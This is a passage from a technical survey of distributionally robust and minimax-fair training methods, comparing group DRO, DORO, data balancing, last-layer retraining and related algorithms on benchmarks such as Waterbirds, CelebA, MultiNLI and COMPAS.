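The toy problem shows the conflict. Suppose 90% of the points are at −1, 8% belong to a minority at +1, and the other 2% are recording errors at −5. The developer knows that the smallest real group makes up 8% of the points. The table gives the squared losses for the two real groups.

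| Training method | Best θ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.92 | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| DRO, radius 1/a − 1 = 11.5 | −1.4 | 0.16 | 5.76 |
| DRO, radius (1/a − 1)² = 132 | −2 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| DRO without the 2% of points with the highest loss | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DRO without the 10% of points with the highest loss | −1 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

With the errors in the data, DRO leaves both real groups worse off than average-loss training does. Removing the worst 2% of points fixes this, but removing the worst 10% discards the whole minority along with the errors, and the minority's loss is then higher than under average-loss training.

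Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found the same sensitivity in real data. They used COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records labeled by whether each person reoffended within two years. DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, both on average and for the worst-served group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained a model on average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, average-loss training became only slightly worse, but DRO became much worse. Removing examples by their loss does not distinguish bad records from unusual people, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have removed some valid examples.

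Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction of examples with the highest losses at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, on recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and on recognising toxic online comments (CivilComments). Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Average loss | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared DORO |
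|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% / 68.8% | 67.9% / 67.3% | 69.6% / 69.2% |
| CelebA | 95.0% / 53.9% | 83.9% / 67.8% | 82.2% / 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% / 64.6% | 90.1% / 65.6% | 90.1% / 67.2% |

The largest benefit came on the photographs, where DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and lowered average accuracy by 11. Discarding the highest losses added half a point for the worst group there, well within the uncertainty of the measurements. On COMPAS, discarding them turned a drop in worst-group accuracy into a small gain.

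Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer to the open question. But they used group labels to choose among the trained models and to set the assumed group size and the fraction to discard. They tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

The smallest group on CelebA made up about 0.8% of the images, but DORO protected the worst-served group best with an assumed share of 25%. A developer who followed the theory and entered the true share would have had a worse model. In several of these tests, DORO also discarded 1% of the examples, which is more than the smallest group contained. Duchi and Namkoong had already called the choice of radius an important open question and suggested trying settings on deliberately different slices of the training data, such as examples grouped by loss or outcome.

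### Choosing a model without labels

Later methods often keep the same dependence on labels. *ProME* (2026) trains on artificial subsets of the data that stand in for the unknown groups, but it still uses group labels in the validation set to select the final model. Such a method suits a developer who can label a few hundred examples but not the whole training set, though it does not help if the developer doesn't know which groups exist.

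Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, go further and use no group labels in training or validation on their medical data. Their models rank patients by how soon an event such as death is likely to occur. Such models often compare each patient with others still at risk, so one patient's contribution to the loss depends on other patients. DORO assumes a separate loss for each example, so it cannot handle this dependence directly. Kim and colleagues adjust all the patients' weights together, reducing the influence of suspected outliers and increasing the influence of the hardest remaining cases.

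One simulation used a mix of 90% majority, 8% minority and 2% outliers. Accuracy was measured by the C-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. For the worse-served group, a standard model had a C-index of about 0.55, and the new method reached about 0.70. Results from chi-squared DRO fluctuated widely during training.

On real data, the researchers chose settings for the DRO methods by average loss on the worst 5% or 10% of validation patients, regardless of group, and settings for the standard models by fit to all validation patients. They also altered some patients' survival times to create outliers in the training data. For breast cancer patients, a linear version of the method had a C-index of 0.61 for the worst group and 0.68 overall, compared with 0.50 and 0.62 for a standard model. Ordinary chi-squared DRO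 reached 0.57 and 0.67.

On a second dataset, of blood proteins and survival, the worst group's score rose only from 0.618 to 0.631, less than the typical variation between runs. Error in the predicted survival probabilities rose from 0.100 to 0.119. The breast cancer result is evidence that a developer can sometimes choose a useful model without labels. But the researchers added the outliers themselves, and real recording errors may look more like real patients' data.

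### Estimating the groups instead

Other researchers try to recover the missing labels. *Grad2Fair* (2026), which deals with data about connected people, such as members of a social network, distinguishes methods that improve the worst-off group's results without labels from methods that first predict each person's group. Methods that rely on predicted groups protect the wrong people when the predictions are wrong, and errors are likely where the other data reveal little about group membership.

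*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes learning the groups and the models together. One classifier sorts people into groups by their inputs, and each group gets its own model. Training aims for each group to do at least as well with its own model as with a single shared model or another group's model. Using separate models avoids the compromise that came from using a single model in the toy problem. But the learned groups may not match any demographic category, and a small group may still have too few examples to train a good model.

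Estimated labels can also be used only to measure a gap between groups. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe a system at LinkedIn that estimates the race or ethnicity of members in the United States from their surnames, where they live, and a small survey in which members reported their own. Encryption and added statistical noise limit what the system reveals about any individual. A company can use such estimates to check whether a DRO-trained model helped the groups the company wanted to protect, which the training loss alone cannot show.

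## Birds, faces and sentence pairs: group DRO and simpler rivals

When a developer knows each training example's group, group DRO can directly minimise the highest loss among those groups, rather than guard against every possible reweighting of the data. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues showed how to do this with large neural networks and tested the method on bird photographs, celebrity faces and pairs of sentences. Researchers still use these tests in 2026. Several much simpler methods have come close to group DRO's results on these tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the worst-group objective itself.

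### Three tests with a misleading shortcut

Each test contains a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the right answer that holds for most training examples but fails in some groups.

For the Waterbirds test, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 3,498 landbirds appear on land and 184 on water, while 1,057 waterbirds appear on water and 56 on land. A model that looked only at the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

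About 24% of the women in CelebA's training images are blond, but only 2% of the men are. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore do well on average by rarely calling a man blond.

In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nobody" to write contradictions. As a result, 76% of the pairs with such a word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs.

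| Test | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | Its size | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | Second sentence follows but contains a negation word | 1,521 | 0.7% |

Most of these groups are not social groups. Even in CelebA, the group at risk is blond men, not men in general.

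These tests also differ from the toy problem, in which the two groups needed different answers. Here one rule works for every group, since a model that looked only at the bird could be right on any background. A method may therefore help the smallest group without hurting the others much. Success on these tests is weaker evidence about how a method handles groups that need conflicting predictions from a shared model.

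### How the algorithm shifts weight between groups

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each training step works as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then a random example from that group.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by e raised to the power of the example's loss times a step size.
3. It divides all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
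4. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the example's loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. For simplicity, we use a step size of 1 and update both weights at once. The weights become 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36. Dividing by their total of 1.97 gives 0.31 and 0.69. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights would be 0.48 and 0.52.

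If the losses stayed the same, a second update with a step size of 1 would give weights of 0.17 and 0.83. But training now gives more weight to the group with the higher loss, so that loss should fall. When the losses are equal, both weights grow by the same factor and the division cancels the change. In the toy problem with squared loss, the weights can settle at 0.5 each.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Gradual updates were more stable and allowed a proof that the method works when the loss is convex. After T steps, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof does not cover the three tests. For the same number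 of passes through the data, group DRO's training time was within 5% of that of ordinary training.

The update depends only on how high a group's loss is, not on whether training can reduce it. This is a problem when losses are not comparable across groups, as in multilingual speech recognition.

### Why a perfect fit removes most of the advantage

Sagawa and colleagues took large, standard networks already trained on big collections of images or text and trained them further on each benchmark. With the usual settings, the networks got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group under either objective. This is close to a perfect fit, which is optimal under both objectives, but the networks often failed on new examples from the worst group.

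The researchers then added regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. One form penalises large parameters by adding a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised this multiple from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Another form, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, first for average-loss training and then for group DRO.

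| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With regularisation, average-loss training did worse on the worst group of images and group DRO did much better. The strong penalty kept networks from fitting every training example. On Waterbirds, average-loss training under this penalty got 97.6% of the training images right overall but only 35.7% in the worst group, while group DRO got 97.5% right in the worst group. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.8 points.

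The explanation does not fit every result. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO did not improve results under the usual settings, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Many different networks can fit the training data perfectly, and the two methods presumably found different ones. The right form of regularisation also varied. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped, but a stronger penalty on large parameters left worst-group accuracy the same or lower.

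Even with the strong penalty, group DRO was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a number the developer chooses. With C = 2, which worked best on held-out data, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The larger addition makes group DRO keep lowering the small group's loss even after it matches the other groups' losses.

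The correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. The correction has no effect on average-loss training, because adding a constant to each group's loss does not change which model has the lowest average loss.

Developers may not have to prevent a perfect fit. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* addresses the same problem, that reweighting examples eventually has no effect on a network that fits them all. It proposes a modified loss that still lets training trade one group's performance against another's.

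### Fixed weights and changing weights

A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often throughout training, which in effect gives small groups a fixed larger weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with the other two methods, choosing for each the regularisation and training length that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

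| Test | Average loss | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on all three tests but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image tests, equal weights achieved most of the gain in worst-group accuracy: 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal weights lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. The researchers suspect that this weighting overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

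Sagawa and colleagues proved that, when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups. Convexity also guarantees that such weights exist for the Pareto-efficient models described earlier.

This may not hold when the loss is not convex. Suppose a developer can choose only among models A, B and C, which have the following losses for two groups.

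| Model | Loss for group 1 | Loss for group 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses C. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always at most 0.5, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. No fixed weights select C, even though A and B are each worse than C for one group. With a convex loss, the developer could blend A and B equally and get a loss of at most 0.5 for both groups, lower than C's. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which group DRO has a worst-group loss of 0.6 and every choice of weights leads to a worst-group loss of 1.

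Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem. Equal weights are a guess that worked well for the bird and face images but badly for the sentence pairs.

### Discarding most of the majority

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried an even simpler remedy. They kept every example from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each other group, then trained on average loss. This left only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA and 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

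Idrissi and colleagues added the toxic-comment test CivilComments, whose groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity, such as being female, Black or Muslim. The writer's own identity doesn't affect the grouping. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

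| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal group weights | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Equal-sized groups, rest discarded | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The three methods that use group labels in training showed a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. Discarding data also cut a typical pass from 39 minutes to 5.

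Average-loss training did far better here than in the earlier study, so group DRO's lead shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. Both teams used the same kind of image network. Idrissi and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, penalty on large parameters and length of training, so careful tuning probably explains much of the change. Many later papers still report between 60% and 75% for average-loss training on Waterbirds, which makes any new method's improvement look larger.

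Discarding data works because it removes the shortcut. In a set of 224 images with 56 in each group, the background does not help predict the type of bird. The networks had already learned general visual features from a large image collection, which probably helps explain why so few images were enough. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tests are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the extra data.

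In MultiNLI, by contrast, only 7% of sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn many other cues to do well. Discarding 96% of the pairs leaves it much less to learn from. The researchers suggest that group DRO can discourage a mild shortcut like this one without such a drastic change to the data.

Discarding examples also depends less on regularisation. With weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points for models trained on groups made equal in size by discarding examples, 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 points for equal weights. Theory about linear classifiers suggests why. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, long training without regularisation leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Giving those examples more weight does not move the boundary, but deleting majority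 examples can, because some of them may be among the nearest.

### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network that classifies images computes features in successive layers. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to score each possible answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined whether a network trained on average loss fails to learn useful features or learns them but gives them too little weight.

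They trained networks to minimise average loss on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each network on images of birds against land or water backgrounds and against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst group, land or water background | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
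| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds classified 38% of the worst group correctly, and 94% once the backgrounds were removed. It had learned to recognise the birds themselves, but the backgrounds kept it from using what it had learned.

This does not always happen. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a more complicated picture, on which the label depended. When the pictures were photographs of cars or trucks and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the researchers could not recover the label accurately from the network's features. They could do so if a small share of the training images broke the pattern.

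Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers as average-loss training produced them. The developer discards the last layer and fits a new one to a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. They fitted it ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the results. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Test | Average loss | New last layer | Group DRO |
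|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Training a new last layer brought worst-group accuracy close to group DRO's on every test, although group DRO still led by 3 points on MultiNLI. Average accuracy also fell by a similar amount. This suggests that much of the harm to the worst group came from the last layer's weights, not from missing features.

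The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO, because the new layer learns from validation examples that group DRO used only for choosing settings. *ProME* reports that, with its own network held fixed, fitting a balanced last layer to validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, while fitting it to training images gave 73.8%. On CelebA, the figures were 89.4% and 87.6%. Waterbirds has far fewer training images in its smallest group than CelebA does, so held-out examples seem most valuable when the minority group is tiny.

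### Which group labels each method needs

The methods differ in how many group labels they need. Group DRO, equal group weights and equal-sized groups all need the group of every training example. Deep feature reweighting needs group labels only for the validation set. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a model briefly, treats the examples that model misclassifies as likely minority examples, and repeats them many times in a second round of training. JTT uses no group labels in training, but its developers used them in validation to choose the settings.

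| Method | Training data | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, equal weights or equal-sized groups | Every example | To choose settings |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings |
| Deep feature reweighting | None | To fit the last layer and choose settings |

Group labels matter a lot for choosing settings. Idrissi and colleagues selected their models again by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. Across the four tests, worst-group accuracy fell by a mean of 10.4 points for the models trained on equal-sized groups, 14.9 for group DRO and 15.6 for average-loss training. Doing without group labels in training lowered worst-group accuracy much less. A method that balances only the class labels, such as blond and not blond, reached a mean of 76.2%, 4.3 points below group DRO.

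Results for JTT show the same dependence. *SAGE* (2026) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when developers have group labels for validation and 40.6% when they do not. Average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases, so developers could not detect the drop from the average. Recent papers therefore often sort methods by their use of group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, compares methods that use them in training, only in validation or not at all.

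A few labels may not be enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports erratic results for group DRO on some image tests and attributes them mainly to validation sets with only two examples from each minority group. With two examples, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to compare models reliably.

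In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 collections of images, text and medical data. They found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels. The classes are the correct answers, such as "blond", which the developer already has. This result makes sense for CelebA, where a model that misses blond men also does worse on blond people overall. But this method may miss a gap between two groups that share a label if the smaller group is a tiny part of the class.

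Yang and colleagues also found that raising worst-group accuracy can worsen other important measures of performance. Existing methods improved results for small groups only when the test data differed from the training data in certain ways.

### When the minority itself changes

Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' shares but assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same. That is a strong assumption for waterbirds on land, whose 56 training images can hardly include every kind of waterbird or land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025; ICLR 2026) extends the uncertainty set to cover changes inside groups.

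Jo and colleagues' set contains every mixture of the groups, as in group DRO, but it also lets each group's distribution shift by a limited distance. They use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move to turn one distribution into another, so the shifted distributions can include examples unlike any in the training data. A chi-squared ball would not allow this, because it can only make the observed examples more or less common.

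At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's features just before the last layer a short way in the direction that increases the loss. It then uses this higher loss in the usual group DRO update. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group, so the features of waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of landbirds on land. Training this way minimises an upper bound on the worst loss over the whole set.

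To test the method, the researchers changed the smallest group between training and testing. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training but wore them in testing. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. On a set of coloured handwritten digits, the smallest group was upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

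| Test | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | New method, original | New method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

Jo and colleagues write that existing methods "consistently fail" when the minority shifts. The CelebA result supports this, since glasses lowered group DRO's score by almost 30 points. Average accuracy was still 92.4% because there are so few blond men. But group DRO still scored 91.7% on Waterbirds, and its results on the digits varied by about 8 points between runs, more than the gap between it and the new method.

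The new method only partly solves the problem. It still lost 18 points on CelebA, and its average accuracy under the shift was about a point lower than group DRO's. Retraining the last layer on balanced training data did worse than both methods in all three shifted tests, with worst-group accuracy of 50.3% on CelebA and 28.0% on the digits.

### How much the tests can still show

Both methods in the table did better on the shifted version of Waterbirds than on the original, which looks wrong. Jo and colleagues trace this to a labelling error in the original data, where three landbird species are labelled "waterbird". With the labels corrected, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% for group DRO and from 90.8% to 95.1% for the new method. Group DRO thus gained 3.5 points from the corrected labels, compared with the 0.2 points gained by switching to the new method on the original labels.

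The digits have a similar limit. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that a quarter of their labels are wrong by design. A model that read every digit correctly would therefore score about 75%, and both methods already come within 2 points of that for the worst group. The paper proposes a harder test, in which up to 60% of the labels in the minority groups are wrong and the other groups have no wrong labels.

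The newest published scores leave little room for improvement on the image tests. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy as *ProME* reports it.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| *ProME* | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are too small to rank the methods with confidence. *ProME*'s average on Waterbirds fell to 92.5% when computed over ten runs instead of three. On CivilComments, *ProME* leads by almost 9 points, but the other methods' scores come from earlier papers with their own training procedures, which may explain part of the lead.

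*ProME* also retrains the last layer. On Waterbirds, four versions that trained the earlier layers differently had worst-group accuracies that spanned 12 points. Fitting a new balanced last layer to each version reduced the range to just over 1 point. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ordinary training often learns good enough features.

Most of these results come from tests with only four groups. For *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) redrew images in different visual styles to build 12 datasets, each with 400 groups made by combining 20 subjects with 20 styles. Simple balancing remained competitive, but increasing the number of groups changed which methods performed best. The researchers also got higher worst-group accuracy when they chose settings by accuracy on several of the worst groups instead of only one.

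## Crime rates and rearrest: the lowest worst error or equal errors

In the toy problem with squared loss, minimax fairness and equal errors both lead to θ = 0. The two aims can differ when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the lowest error any model can reach for group 1 is 30%, and a model that reaches it has an error of 10% for group 2. That model satisfies minimax fairness, but equalizing the errors would mean raising group 2's error to at least 30%. Diana and colleagues wrote an algorithm for minimax fairness and compared the two aims on several datasets, including records of crime, rearrest and bicycle hire.

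### A game between a learner and a regulator

The algorithm is a game between two parts of a program. The learner fits models, and the regulator decides how much each group counts.

1. The regulator sets each group's weight to the group's share of the data.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error. In the first round, this is the model that average-loss training would choose.
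3. The regulator updates the weights by the same rule as group DRO, which shifts weight towards groups with higher errors.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

This learner refits the whole model every round, whereas group DRO adjusts the parameters slightly at each step. The final model makes each prediction with one of the refitted models, drawn at random from all the rounds.

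The random draw is essential. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, no weights lead the learner to C. With equal weights, the learner might pick A, which has a loss of 1 for group 2. Group 2's weight then rises and the learner switches to B, which has a loss of 1 for group 1, and the weights become equal again. A random draw from the whole sequence gives both groups an expected loss of about 0.5, lower than C's 0.6. The drawback is that two people with identical records can get different predictions.

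If errors lie between 0 and 1 and there are K groups, Diana and colleagues prove that after

ln K / (2ε²)

rounds the worst group's error is within ε of the lowest possible value. For four groups, getting within 0.05 takes about 280 rounds and getting within 0.01 takes about 6,900. The number of groups matters much less. With 400 groups, getting within 0.05 takes about 1,200 rounds.

To prove this, let m be the lowest possible worst-group error. The minimax model has a weighted error of at most m whatever the weights, so the learner's best model in each round does too. The regulator's update rule is known to guarantee that the weighted error, averaged over the rounds, is at most ε below the average error of the group that did worst overall. That group's average error is therefore at most m + ε, and this average is also its expected error under the random draw.

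The ln K in the formula assumes that the weights start equal. Diana and colleagues start them at the groups' shares, and the usual analysis then gives ln(1/p) instead, where p is the smallest group's share. With four groups, the smallest of which has a 1% share, this term rises from 1.4 to 4.6, so the bound more than triples.

The proof also assumes that the learner always finds the exact best model for the given weights, which linear regression does. In classification, the learner minimises the usual smoother loss instead of the number of mistakes, and the guarantee covers only that loss. Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such cases.

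### A cap on every group's error

Several models can share the lowest worst-group error and still differ in average error. The last small improvement for the worst group may also raise the error for everyone else more than a user will accept. The relaxed version of the algorithm addresses both problems by minimising average error subject to a cap on every group's error.

Each group's weight is proportional to its share of the data plus an extra amount that starts at zero. The regulator raises the extra amount when the group's error exceeds the cap, in proportion to the excess, and lowers it when the error is below the cap, but never below zero.

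| Cap on group loss | Best θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 2.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| 1.44 | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first cap lowers the minority's loss by 0.99 and raises the average loss by 0.09. Going from the second cap to the third lowers the minority's loss by only 0.44 and raises the average by 0.28. Someone who sees the whole curve might well choose −0.5, which neither average-loss training nor minimax fairness would select.

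The guarantee for this version is far weaker. With four groups and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 290,000 rounds, compared with 70 for the original game. Both are worst-case figures, so the algorithm may need far fewer rounds in practice.

### Predicting crime in American communities

The Communities and Crime data cover 1,594 U.S. communities and come from the 1990 census, a police survey and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. Diana and colleagues used linear regression to predict each community's violent crime rate. They grouped communities by their largest racial group.

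Average-loss training gave a mean squared error of 0.005 for communities where white people were the largest group, and the highest error for those where Black people were the largest group. By the end of the game, the highest group error was just under 0.02. Three groups had nearly the same error, and the white-plurality communities had a slightly lower one, roughly three or four times what it had been at the start. The average error also rose.

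The size of the worst group's improvement is less clear. Diana and colleagues give its starting error as 0.3, which is hard to believe. Crime rates in this collection normally run from 0 to 1, so predicting 0.5 for every community would give a squared error of at most 0.25. The figure may be a misprint for 0.03. In that case, the error fell by about a third, not by more than nine tenths.

In minimax solutions, two or more groups often nearly tie for the highest error. If one group alone had the highest error, a slight shift towards a model that suits it better would lower the maximum. Such shifts can continue until another group's error is equally high, or until the first group's error is as low as any model can make it.

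The researchers measured these errors on the same communities they used to fit the model, so errors on new communities could be higher. With 133 inputs, a regression can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, especially in a group with few communities. The COMPAS errors below were also measured on the training data. On two larger datasets, the researchers held back a quarter of the examples for testing. The errors for bicycle hire in Seoul were almost the same on new data as in training. For network connections, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on new data.

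### Why equal errors cannot do better

Suppose a model gives every group the same error, E. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error of all the available models, so its worst-group error is at most E. Every group therefore has an error of E or less under the minimax model.

The minimax model is therefore at least as good for every group as any equal-error model, provided that both models come from the same class and are judged by the same measure of error. It still may not improve on average-loss training for every group, as the results for the white-plurality communities show. *Maximin Relative Improvement* adds that there may be no Pareto-efficient model with equal risks, in which case the minimax solution is the efficient model closest to equality.

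The bicycle data are the simplest example of the difference. Diana and colleagues predicted hourly rentals, treating the four seasons as groups. Requiring equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst season without changing anything else.

The COMPAS models predicted whether 4,904 defendants from Broward County, Florida, grouped by race and by sex, would be rearrested within two years. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325. An existing equal-error algorithm, used with the same kind of classifier, gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, about 6 percentage points above the minimax model's highest group error.

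Diana and colleagues explain that equalizing errors required raising them for the better-served groups, and that only a model that was worse for everyone could do this. But they also describe an easy way to equalize errors by taking the minimax model and adding mistakes for the better-served groups, which would leave the worst-served group's error at about 0.325. Most of that group's extra error therefore probably comes from the equal-error algorithm or its simple classifier, not from equality itself.

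### Counting only false alarms

Overall error gives equal weight to false predictions of rearrest and missed rearrests. Diana and colleagues note that false predictions may matter more, because they can lead to someone's imprisonment. Minimising the highest false positive rate alone is trivial, since a model that never predicts rearrest has a rate of zero in every group. So they used the relaxed algorithm with a cap on false positives.

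| COMPAS model | Highest false positive rate of any group | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Cap of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Lowest average error | about 0.37 | lowest |

With the cap of 0.05, the model does only slightly better than predicting that no defendant will be rearrested. If about 44% of the defendants were rearrested, as the first row suggests, a model with these error rates misses about four in five of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how a court uses the prediction.

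In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) avoided the trivial solution by splitting each group again by correct label, for example into women who were rearrested and women who were not. Minimising the worst subgroup's error then limits both missed cases and false alarms. They proved that, unless the best model gives everyone the same label, at least two subgroups tie for the highest error, one with positive labels and one with negative labels.

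### Levelling down

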